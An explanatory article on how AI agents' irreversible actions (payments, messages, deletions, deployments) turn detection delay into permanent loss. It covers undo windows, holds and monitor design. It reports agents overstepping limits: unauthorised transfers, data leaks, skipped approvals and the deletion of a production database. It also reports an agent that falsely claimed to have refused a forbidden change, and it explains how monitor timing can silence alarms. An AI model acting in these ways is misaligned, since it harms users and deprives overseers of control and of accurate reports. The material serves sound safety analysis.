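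Recalling an email removes it from the recipient's mailbox after delivery. Microsoft's mail service can do this only if the sender and recipient belong to the same organization, where the same administrators control both mailboxes. An outside recipient keeps the original, and the sender can only send a second email asking them to ignore or delete it.

Like deleting a web post, successfully recalling a message doesn't affect what a reader has already learned, or any screenshot or forwarded copy. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a company can lower the class of many tools if it documents a reason, such as a saved copy of a private file, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure. Recall is still worth trying when an agent has sent a salary list to 200 employees, because each copy removed unread means one fewer person knows the salaries.

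A confirmation step before sending can prevent some of these mistakes. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, added one to a scheduling agent that might otherwise set up a meeting with the wrong person. The agent shows the proposed schedule and asks the user to confirm it.

Agents can also disclose information without a messaging tool. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can contain private data, which the site's operator then receives. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for this. Once an agent has read data during a session, the rule requires approval for any tool that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

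They applied the rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks, and the rule would have required approval for all 29. A simpler rule that required approval for actions that change something would have required it for 18. The stricter rule caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible disclosures. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. But both rules would have interrupted the agent about 1.6 times per harmless run, and the recordings can't show whether users would have refused the harmful requests.

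### Deployments

Deploying software means putting a new version into use, either on a company's own servers or by publishing it for others to install. A company that has kept the previous version can often restore it on its own servers within minutes. A gradual release limits how many users a faulty version reaches in the meantime. Restoring the old version doesn't reverse what the faulty one did, such as charging customers twice.

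Database changes often make a deployment hard to undo. Suppose an agent deploys a version that stores customers' first and last names in two new columns and deletes the old column for full names. If engineers bring back the previous version, it fails because it needs the old column. They could restore the database from a backup made before the deployment, but this would discard every order placed since. They could also rebuild the old column from the two new ones, which works for most names but may not reproduce all the original entries exactly.

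Engineers usually make database changes in stages so that they can easily return to the previous version of the software. They add the new columns, have the software write to both the old and new ones, and delete the old column only when they no longer expect to go back. An agent that carries out all the stages at once removes the period in which going back would have been easy.

Publishing a software package puts copies beyond the publisher's control. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets a publisher withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it, and sets stricter conditions after that. Withdrawal stops new downloads from the registry, but the package stays on computers that have already installed it and in the private caches that many companies run. The publisher can release a corrected version, but users have to install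 it.

A deployment can also expose a secret, such as a password or an access key inside a published file. Deleting the file from the latest version leaves the secret in the project's history and in every copy that others have downloaded. Revoking the secret and issuing a new one makes the exposed copy useless from then on, but doesn't bring back data that someone has already taken with it. Revocation can also be slow to take full effect. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a credential saved by an agent can keep granting access long after the user intended it to lapse.

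### When others act before the undo

A service may keep old data for months, but restoring it repairs the damage only if nobody has acted on the error. Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop from $900 to $90 at 17:00. The shop keeps its version history for 90 days, so an employee can restore the old price with one click. At 17:20 a customer places an order at $90, and at 18:00 the warehouse ships it.

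If the employee corrects the price at 17:15, nothing is lost. At 17:40 the shop also has to cancel an order and apologise to the customer. After 18:00 it has to accept the loss or try to get the goods back. The window for a complete repair is therefore the shorter of two periods:

effective undo window = min(retention period, time until someone first acts on the effect) = min(90 days, 20 minutes) = 20 minutes

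Other people's decisions can also make an action impossible to fully undo. If an agent enters a wrong sales figure and a manager signs a lease because of it, correcting the figure doesn't cancel the lease. Similarly, a bank may still be able to ask for a transfer back, but the recipient may have already spent the money.

Copying is easier to miss because it often happens on a schedule. A wrong address might go to the billing system at midnight and to a delivery company at two in the morning, and someone then has to correct it in three places. Ding and colleagues describe the same problem with deletion, where a request reaches only some of the systems that hold a record, or the record survives in data derived from it. The 435 works they surveyed include more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve stored information than on recovering from errors in it. When an alarm sounds, pausing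 scheduled exports and shipments as well as the agent can help keep the error from spreading while people investigate.

As with the dropped SQLite table, undoing an action can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi saved a copy of a file, made an agent's edit, and then added a later edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four variants of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

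In one Git case, a colleague's commit sat on top of the agent's. Moving the branch back one commit removed the colleague's commit from its history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Adding a check for later changes prevented this removal, but the agent's mistake stayed in the project until someone dealt with it by hand.

The windows in this table assume that nobody has acted on the effect yet.

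| Kind of action | Undo mechanism | Typical window | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the delete marker, or restore an old version or backup | 7 to 90 days with Google's soft delete; none if the service erases at once and no backup exists | Data entered since the backup, original creation dates, some access rules |
| Payment by card | Cancel before settlement, then refund or dispute | Often about a day to cancel; 60 days from the statement to report a billing error under Regulation Z | Fees, time without the money, a loss that the seller may bear |
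| Payment by instant transfer | Hold the order before sending it; afterwards, ask for a return or bring a legal claim | Seconds | The whole amount if the recipient doesn't return it |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | Replace the transfer before the network confirms it; afterwards, ask the recipient | Minutes | The whole amount if the recipient doesn't return it |
| Message | Cancel during a sending delay, or recall it inside one organization | 30 seconds in Gmail, up to two hours with an Outlook rule | What readers have learned, and any copies they made |
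| Deployment | Return to the previous version, withdraw the package, revoke exposed secrets | Until someone removes data that the old version needs; 72 hours for a new npm package | Effects of the faulty version, installed copies, anything taken with the secret |

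## How detection delay turns into permanent loss

If an agent overwrites files that have a version history and then emails a confidential price list to a competitor, an alarm an hour later still leaves time to restore the files. To protect the prices, someone would have had to stop the agent before it sent the email. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A reversible effect costs only the work of repairing it and the harm it does until then.
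2. An irreversible effect is permanent as soon as it happens, so a later alarm recovers none of it.
3. Detection delay therefore causes permanent loss only through effects that nobody can undo by the time someone stops the agent.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes matter mainly once they reach the outside world. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed recorded runs of agents on customer-service and programming tasks. For leading models, each additional deviation in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect. The study measured task success, not harm, and many actions that change the environment are reversible, so its findings support the argument only indirectly.

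### Where the argument needs qualifying

The harm a reversible effect does before its repair can itself be permanent, as with the working day lost when an agent locks every employee out of their email. This harm also grows faster than the delay, because the agent's early changes go on doing harm while it makes new ones. If the agent makes *a* reversible changes a minute, and each does harm *h* per minute until someone repairs them all at time *D*, then:

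interim harm = a × h × D² / 2

Suppose an agent makes six changes a minute, and each change costs one cent for every minute it stays in place. The interim harm is $27 after 30 minutes and $108 after an hour, so doubling the delay quadruples the harm. Even an agent with no irreversible tools can do a lot of damage if nobody notices for long enough.

Repairs can also become too expensive to carry out. If an agent makes 5,000 wrong edits to customer records and each takes two minutes to fix, the repair takes 167 hours of work. Restoring the whole database would be quicker but would erase what customers have entered since. The company may reasonably decide to fix the worst errors and live with the rest, although it could have reversed any one of them. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, notes that people make such mistakes one at a time, while an agent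 can make a hundred in a minute. (An API is the interface through which software calls a service.)

Some effects become irreversible even if the agent does nothing further. For example, if Google's soft delete keeps a file for seven days, the file can't be recovered after that. The second step of the argument is therefore more accurate if it says that an effect becomes permanent when its undo window closes. For an email to an outsider, the window closes on delivery.

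An undo window is also useless if nobody ever notices the drift. miclchen's argument that monitoring doesn't have to be perfect if someone can undo the damage holds only if the drift is eventually detected. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on simulated company databases and compared the data before and after each run. In one model family, agents made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused to make it. Anyone who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal and had no reason to undo anything.

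An alarm can still prevent further consequences after an irreversible effect. If an agent publishes a password, the company can't undo the disclosure, but a quick alarm lets it change the password before a thief uses it.

The word "irreversible" can also be applied too widely. In Khurdi's main test, an agent handles a request to change a company's computer systems and should stop and wait for a review board to approve it. If the agent moves the request forward anyway, an employee can reset the request's status, but Khurdi still counts the damage as irreversible because the reset doesn't restore an authorisation that never existed. By this reasoning every unauthorised action is irreversible, since nobody can change the fact that the agent took it. If the term refers to effects, the loss becomes permanent only when someone carries out a change they can't undo, which a fast alarm can still prevent.

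Many irreversible effects are trivial, so a count of irreversible actions measures loss only if each action is weighted by its severity. The order of the actions also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are available later, so the loss it causes includes everything that follows from it. For example, an agent that books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city may then book a hotel and a car there.

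### A model of the loss

A simple model estimates how many irreversible actions a drifting agent takes before someone stops it. If it takes *a* actions a minute, a share *p* of them is irreversible, and the exposure time is *D* minutes, then:

expected irreversible actions = a × p × D

If the agent takes six actions a minute, it takes 180 actions in an exposure time of 30 minutes. If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible on average, the expected number of irreversible actions is 180 × 0.008 = 1.44. If each action has the same chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one irreversible action is 1 − 0.992¹⁸⁰, or about 76%.

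Only the 76% depends on the independence assumption; the average of 1.44 holds without it. Suppose the agent sends its messages in batches of ten and the overall share is still 0.8%. The expected number of batches is then 0.144, so the chance of any irreversible action falls to about 13%, but each batch does ten times the damage. A drifting agent that repeats one mistake, such as emailing a whole customer list, is closer to this case than to one where actions are independent.

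A hold or an undo window reduces the loss because the most recent actions are still recoverable when someone stops the agent. If the window lasts *w* minutes, only actions older than that have become permanent:

expected permanent effects = a × p × E[max(D − w, 0)]

E[…] is the average over many incidents. An incident shorter than the window contributes nothing to it. If every incident lasted exactly 30 minutes, a 31-minute hold would prevent all permanent loss, as long as whoever stops the agent also cancels the queued actions.

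Exposure times vary. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes, so that most incidents are short and a few are long. About 5% of incidents then outlast a 90-minute hold. These continue for another 30 minutes and cause 1.44 permanent effects each, on average. The average over all incidents is therefore 0.05 × 1.44, or about 0.07, which means the hold prevents about 95% of the loss.

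This result depends heavily on how common very long incidents are. Suppose 19 out of 20 incidents last ten minutes and the twentieth lasts 410 minutes. The mean is still 30 minutes, but the 90-minute hold now reduces the expected loss only from 1.44 to 0.77. The long incident accounts for about two thirds of the original loss, most of which the hold is too short to prevent. Choosing the length of a hold therefore requires knowing about the longest detection delays as well as the average.

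| Protection | Exposure time (mean of 30 minutes) | Expected permanent effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any distribution | 1.44 |
| 30-minute hold | Exponential | 0.53 |
| 90-minute hold | Exponential | 0.07 |
| 90-minute undo window, repair starts 25 minutes after the stop | Exponential | 0.16 |
| 90-minute hold | 19 incidents of 10 minutes, one of 410 | 0.77 |

An undo window protects less than a hold of the same length because it keeps running after the agent stops. Held actions never take effect if someone cancels them at the stop, whereas actions covered by an undo window have already taken effect, and someone has to find and reverse them before time runs out. In the invoice example, the firm contacted its bank 25 minutes after an employee stopped the agent, when a 90-minute window would have had only 65 minutes left.

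Holds and undo windows also differ in the harm an action can do in the meantime. An action on hold does no harm of its own, because nobody can read an email that is still in a queue or spend a payment that hasn't left the account. During an undo window, the action has already taken effect. If an agent sets a wrong price, for example, customers can order at that price, and their orders may end the window early.

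A hold delays correct actions along with wrong ones. miclchen describes an agent that treats an email as sent while it is still waiting for review, then sends a follow-up about a message the recipient has never seen. Someone may also have to review the queue. miclchen guesses that checking 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes on a well-designed review screen.

At the rates in the example, though, only about three actions an hour would need a hold (6 × 60 × 0.008 = 2.88), and the other 357 could go ahead immediately. This works only if the software can tell which actions are irreversible, and the disagreements between tool labels suggest it will sometimes be wrong.

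### What the 0.8% measures

The 0.8% figure comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged each call from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

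The researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting customers' data by hand. They also couldn't link separate requests into sessions. If an agent deletes one copy of a file in the morning and the last copy in the afternoon, a judge that sees only one request may misclassify it. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real use from tests and simulations, so some calls may have had no real effect.

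The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of it, and a coding agent may edit a file dozens of times before it does anything irreversible. If a customer-service agent makes five reversible calls and then sends a reply, one in six of its actions is irreversible, compared with close to 100% for the invoice-paying agent.

Anthropic measured the share of irreversible actions in ordinary traffic, but the model needs the share for agents that have drifted, and this is the largest gap between the study and the model. The share for drifted agents could be higher or lower. An agent that keeps searching for information it already has may do nothing irreversible for hours, but in the tests by Cao and colleagues, much of the late drift involved sending, posting or scheduling things that nobody had asked for. If the share among drifting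 agents were 8% instead of 0.8%, the expected number of irreversible actions in 30 minutes would be 14.4. The 0.8% is therefore best used as a starting value until operators can calculate the share from their own logs.

In the same study, the median Claude Code turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The 30-minute exposure time therefore fits a long unattended run better than a typical coding session. An agent that finishes early stops adding to the damage, but the undo windows for its earlier actions keep running until someone checks.

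Users also tend to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring actively, which seems reasonable. But interrupting an agent after it has taken an irreversible action can only prevent the next one, while refusing approval would have prevented the first.

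Claude classified 80% of calls in the public API sample as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. These shares are probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

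### Tests of destructive behaviour

Developers also test how often their models take harmful actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes tests in realistic workplace software such as email, messaging and sales tools. The tasks contain traps, including ambiguous instructions and files that are easy to confuse, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should pause and ask the user.

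| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

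(Some rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur.)

Destructive actions such as data loss were the rarest outcome in the table. Payments, leaks and messages were more common and also have the shortest undo windows, so a test that covered only deletions would miss most of the permanent loss. The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made less difference to Astra, which had fewer to begin with, and didn't reduce Astra's data leaks.

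Results for the same model vary a lot between tests. OpenAI's earlier card for the GPT-5.6 models includes a test of whether a model can complete a task without overwriting a user's changes. Sol scored 0.83 out of 1 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This suggests a much higher rate of accidental data loss than the 2.9% in the workplace tests. The pattern is reversed for payments, where Sol scored 0.98 for asking before financial transactions in the earlier card but made unauthorised ones in 7.4% of the workplace tasks designed to mislead it.

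Anthropic's models have improved on similar tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. But in the later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive when it takes them.

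Some failures come from following an instruction too readily. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In one case, an instruction escalated from archiving a limited set of items to deleting items in bulk. The model deleted them without asking and reported success. In another, three models made an implausible bank transfer after checking the balance, and one of them entered the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". Whether this counts as drift depends on what the user meant, which is why *AgentAbstain* argues that the agent should have asked.

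A model can also pass a test and still cause the damage later. In 2,128 runs of 20 tasks on nine models, Khurdi found no combination of model and task that produced damage every time. More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks. On the task that required the review board's approval, Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without it in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in 5 of 32.

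A single test of Opus 4.6 on this task would therefore have looked clean about 84% of the time. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Not all of this damage was permanent, since it includes bypassed approvals. But in 9 of the 12 damaging runs on another task, Mistral's model deleted a record outside its task that no available tool could restore.

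These rates can't replace the 0.8% in the model, because they measure the share of runs in which something went wrong, not the share of a drifting agent's actions that are irreversible. But they suggest that testing before deployment won't remove the need to detect drift while an agent is working.

### Why detection takes time

A monitor often can't tell from a single action whether an agent has drifted, since normal work also includes odd-looking steps. If it raises an alarm at the first odd step, people will get so many false alarms that they stop responding. If it waits for more evidence, the agent keeps acting. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proposed measuring a detector by the average time between false alarms and by its worst-case expected delay.

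Suppose the monitor gives each action a score *x*. Normal actions produce scores with probabilities f₀(x), and drifting ones with probabilities f₁(x). The information per action, *I*, measures how different the two are:

I = average of ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) over drifting actions

This quantity is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *G* is the average number of actions between false alarms, then, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out, no detector can have a worst-case expected delay much below:

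minimum delay ≈ ln(G) / I

The formula becomes exact as G grows very large. Intuitively, each drifting action adds I units of evidence on average, and the monitor needs about ln(G) units before it can raise an alarm without too many false alarms.

Suppose a check marks 20% of normal actions as unusual and 40% of drifting ones. The information per action is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.1. If the company accepts one false alarm in 10,000 actions, the minimum delay is ln(10,000) / 0.1, or about 92 actions. At six actions a minute, that is 15 minutes of drift, with a false alarm about every 28 hours.

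CUSUM (cumulative sum) approaches this minimum by keeping a running total. In this example, each action that the check marks as unusual adds ln(2) ≈ 0.69 to the total, and every other action subtracts 0.29, but the total never falls below zero. During normal work, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays low. After drift begins, the total rises by about 0.1 per action on average, and the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches about 9.2.

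Accepting more false alarms does little to shorten the delay. With one false alarm in 100 actions instead of one in 10,000, the minimum delay is still 46 actions, and someone would have to deal with a false alarm every 17 minutes. Better information shortens the delay much more. A check that flags 1% of normal actions and 90% of drifting ones provides about 3.8 units of information per action, which reduces the minimum to two or three actions.

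Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to text that a language model makes up, measuring delay in tokens (words or parts of words). With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Including the missed onsets, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin found that the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information available in the measurements, and that recalibrating it didn't help. These ratios may not carry over from made-up text to an agent's actions, but they are a reason to treat the 92 actions as an optimistic figure.

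The calculation also assumes that someone knows exactly what normal behaviour looks like. But an agent's normal behaviour changes with its tasks. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the minimum delay to cases where normal behaviour could follow any of a range of patterns. The minimum then depends on how much the drift differs from the normal pattern most like it. For example, an agent that handles both support tickets and refunds has a wider range of normal behaviour than one that only answers tickets, so a wrong refund stands out less.

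Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this kind of monitoring for language models in use, where each interaction is scored and a shift in the scores raises an alarm. Xie warns that model updates, new users and changes in tools can also shift the scores. A monitor may therefore raise an alarm when only the agent's surroundings have changed.

The minimum doesn't apply to every kind of drift. If normal work never includes a certain action, such as a payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, a single instance is conclusive, and a program can block it before it takes effect. If an agent makes one wrong guess and then carries on normally, collecting more data won't help because no further drifting actions follow. Statistical monitoring suits drift that continues for many actions, each of which looks only slightly suspicious.

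Even the best possible detector allows some damage from that kind of drift. In the example, the agent takes 92 actions before the alarm, of which 0.7 are irreversible on average, and it takes more while someone responds. A hold prevents this loss only if it lasts longer than the detection delay and the response time combined.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a related argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, independently, Claude Henry (1974) considered choices such as whether to build on a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Someone who waits can still choose either option after learning more, which someone who builds now can't do. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value (Arrow and Fisher's version is also known as quasi-option value). It exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

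Suppose an agent is about to delete an old database. Deleting it saves $100 in storage if nobody needs the data, which is 95% likely. If someone does need it, the loss is $1,500. The agent could instead wait an hour and ask the owner, who knows whether anyone needs the data. The delay costs $10.

| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete | None | $0 |
| Delete now | 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,500 | $20 |
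| Ask first, then delete if nobody needs the data | 0.95 × $100 − $10 | $85 |

An agent that compared only deleting now with never deleting would delete, since $20 is more than nothing. But asking first is worth $65 more than deleting now. Asking is better whenever the chance of a mistake is above $10 / $1,500, or about 0.7%, so it would still be better if the agent were 99% sure.

If someone could restore the database for $20, deleting it now would have an expected value of 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $20 = $94, which is better than waiting. The same uncertainty therefore justifies a delay before an irreversible action but not before one that is cheap to reverse.

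Waiting has value only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the owner doesn't reply and the agent deletes the database after an hour anyway, the company has paid $10 for nothing. But even if asking prevented only half of the mistakes, the average result would be $47.50, more than twice that of deleting now. Waiting can also cause an irreversible loss, for example if an agent holds back a security fix while an attacker is inside the system.

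The same comparison applies to a hold on all of an agent's irreversible actions. Suppose drift begins once in every 1,000 hours of work. In that time, the agent from the earlier example takes about 2,880 legitimate irreversible actions, and a 90-minute hold delays all of them. The hold prevents about 1.37 permanent mistakes, or one for roughly every 2,100 delays. If a delay costs ten cents on average, the hold is worthwhile when the average irreversible mistake costs more than about $210. A company could improve this ratio by holding only the actions where a mistake would cost the most, such as payments above $1,000, and letting routine messages go out at once.

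## How long drift goes unnoticed in tests and real incidents

A 90-minute hold works only if people usually notice drift and stop the agent within 90 minutes. In one recent test, a good monitor flagged most drift on the action where it began. In real incidents, people have found out anywhere from seconds to months later, often after the agent had finished.

### Testing the timing of alarms

Most safety benchmarks for agents score only the run as a whole, so an alarm on the last step counts as much as one on the first. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also measures when the alarm comes. It contains 9,429 runs of coding agents and labels where the drift begins in every run that drifts.

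The runs are synthetic. The researchers collected 127 incident patterns from agents they had monitored and from public databases of attacks and AI failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs for the same task. In one run the agent does its job, and in the other it departs from the job at a known step, in ways such as leaking data, gaining extra permissions, misusing computing power, tampering with software that others install, destroying data or setting up hidden access. Reviewers with a security background checked the runs, which average 12.7 steps.

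The main measure is the Early Intervention Rate (EIR):

EIR = drifting runs whose first alarm comes 0 to 3 steps after the onset / drifting runs with any alarm

Suppose ten runs drift and a monitor raises an alarm in eight of them: two before the onset, five within three steps after it and one later. The EIR is 5/8, or about 0.63. Alarms before the onset don't count as successes, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet. The EIR leaves out the two runs without an alarm, so a monitor can have a high EIR and still miss most drift. Multiplying the EIR by the share of drifting runs with an alarm corrects for this. The result is 5/8 × 8/10 = 0.5, which means the monitor raised an alarm within three steps after the onset in half of the drifting runs.

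Felicia and colleagues compared four monitors on 216 runs, half of which drifted. The runs were built from incident patterns not used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Drifting runs flagged | EIR | All drifting runs flagged in time | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher with 847 rules | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% | 77.8% |
| Constraint checker with 23 categories | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% | 25.0% |
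| Pattern matcher that passes unclear steps to a language model | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% | 44.4% |
| Language model that judges every step | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% | 5.6% |

The pattern matcher scored 86%, but the timing of its alarms was no better than chance. A monitor that raised its alarm at a random step in every run would have an EIR of 0.24. On average, the pattern matcher's alarm came five steps before the onset, because its rules also matched ordinary code.

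A premature alarm can still prevent damage if it stops the agent, but this monitor would also stop nearly four in five clean runs. If a person reviewed the alarm instead, they would find nothing wrong yet and would probably let the agent continue.

Felicia and colleagues tested one broad set of rules, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. A narrow rule that blocks every call to delete a production database would fire exactly when it should. But narrow rules miss whatever nobody thought to forbid. The constraint checker flagged none of the runs in which the agent gained extra permissions or misused computing power.

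The language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, did far better, coming close to the 0.92 that people achieved. Whenever it detected a destructive action, it did so in time. Its EIR was lower for extra permissions (0.72) and leaked data (0.78), but these figures are rough because each category had only about 18 drifting runs. If the pattern holds, the judge catches deletions, which a backup can often reverse, more reliably than leaks, which nobody can reverse.

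Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on when the monitor receives each action. The benchmark's monitor judges an action before the software executes it, so an alarm on the onset can block the first harmful step. A monitor that read the same action in a log a moment later would be just as accurate, but it could not prevent the loss if the action had deleted the only copy of a file.

An alarm counts as early even if it comes three steps after the onset. That is reasonable when the agent is editing files with a version history, but when the onset is an email to an outsider, even one step is too late. Most of the judge's early alarms came on the onset itself, so the three-step allowance inflates its results only slightly.

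The benchmark also measures how much of an agent's text an alarm keeps from taking effect once drift has begun. The judge scored 91%. This measure weights text by length, so a long harmless script counts more than a one-line command that erases a database.

False alarms become a bigger problem when drift is rare. In the benchmark's larger test set, 8.1% of runs drift, and at that rate 60% of the judge's alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 drifted, about one alarm in 60 would be correct at the same error rates. A company would have to review many false alarms or block a lot of legitimate work.

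The 0.89 is probably close to a best case, because language models wrote the examples of drift on request, and these have a definite starting point and are cleaner than real logs. An agent that confuses two databases may take exactly the same steps as it would if it had the right one.

### Alarms calibrated in seconds

Many monitors add up evidence over a run and let old evidence fade, often according to clock time. This suits a machine that reports at a steady rate, but an agent may act every second in one company and every few minutes in another, where each action waits for a slow test or a person's approval. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, found that this difference in pace alone can make the same monitor either alarm constantly or stay silent.

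The simplest monitor in his experiments keeps a score between 0 and 1. Each action that produces an error adds 0.15, the score halves every 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7.

If the agent acts once a second, the score hardly fades between actions, and five errors in a row trigger the alarm. Once the score reaches 1, it takes 77 seconds without an error to fall below 0.7. That is 77 actions at this rate, and the longest run Modgil used had 59, so the alarm tends to stay on until the end of the run.

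If the agent acts once a minute, the score loses about 24% between actions. Even when every action fails, the highest score it can approach is:

0.15 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.62

The alarm can never sound, however badly the agent is doing.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs and changed only the time between actions. The table shows results for a more elaborate monitor, which tracks simulated frustration with the same 150-second half-life.

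| Seconds between actions | Runs with any alarm | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

A company could therefore stop its own monitor from raising alerts by adding an approval step that makes the agent wait a minute before each action. The monitor's screen would then look the same whether or not the agent was behaving well.

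It is unclear which failure is more common in practice. Modgil timed five runs of a small, fast model and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, which would keep the alarm on almost constantly. He later corrected the paper to limit this finding to the set-up he measured. In a companion study, agents built on larger models acted more slowly, and in shorter sessions the monitor had too little evidence to raise an alarm.

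A CUSUM monitor that subtracts a fixed amount from its score per action, instead of per second, raised the same alarms at every speed. It still raised about 26 in a typical run, more than a reviewer would want to read. In the frustration monitor, sounding the alarm only when the score first rises past the threshold reduced the number to three or fewer per run. But no version's alarms reliably matched the moments when human reviewers would have stepped in, and those reviewers often disagreed with each other.

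At the measured pace of 1.53 seconds per action, the three-step allowance in *StepShield* lasts less than five seconds. That is enough time for a program to stop an agent, but not for a person who first has to read the alarm.

### Review after a session ends

Some monitors review an agent's work only after it finishes. In March 2026, OpenAI described one such system for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' tool calls and reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. The version OpenAI described reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion.

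Those 30 minutes start when the session ends, not when the drift begins. If an agent drifts ten minutes into a two-hour session, up to 140 minutes can pass before the automatic review, and the human review takes more time. The delay is longest for drift early in a long session, when the agent also has the most time left to build on its mistake.

A review of this kind can't limit what the agent does during the session, but it can start the repair while many actions are still reversible. Someone could still restore a file from Google's soft delete or withdraw a new npm package 140 minutes after the drift began. An instant payment would be final, and an email sent at the onset with a two-hour hold would have gone out 20 minutes earlier.

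### Deletions that finished before anyone could react

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said a single API call to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

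A faster alarm after the event wouldn't have prevented this loss, because the agent caused it with a single call. A monitor would have had to check the call before the software sent it, as in *StepShield*.

Deletions that involve many files leave only slightly more time to intervene. In September 2026 a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. His post is the only source and has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* calls the deletion alleged. At the claimed rate of about 470 files a second, he would still have lost almost half of them if a monitor had raised an alarm after 20 seconds and he had needed another 30 to stop the agent.

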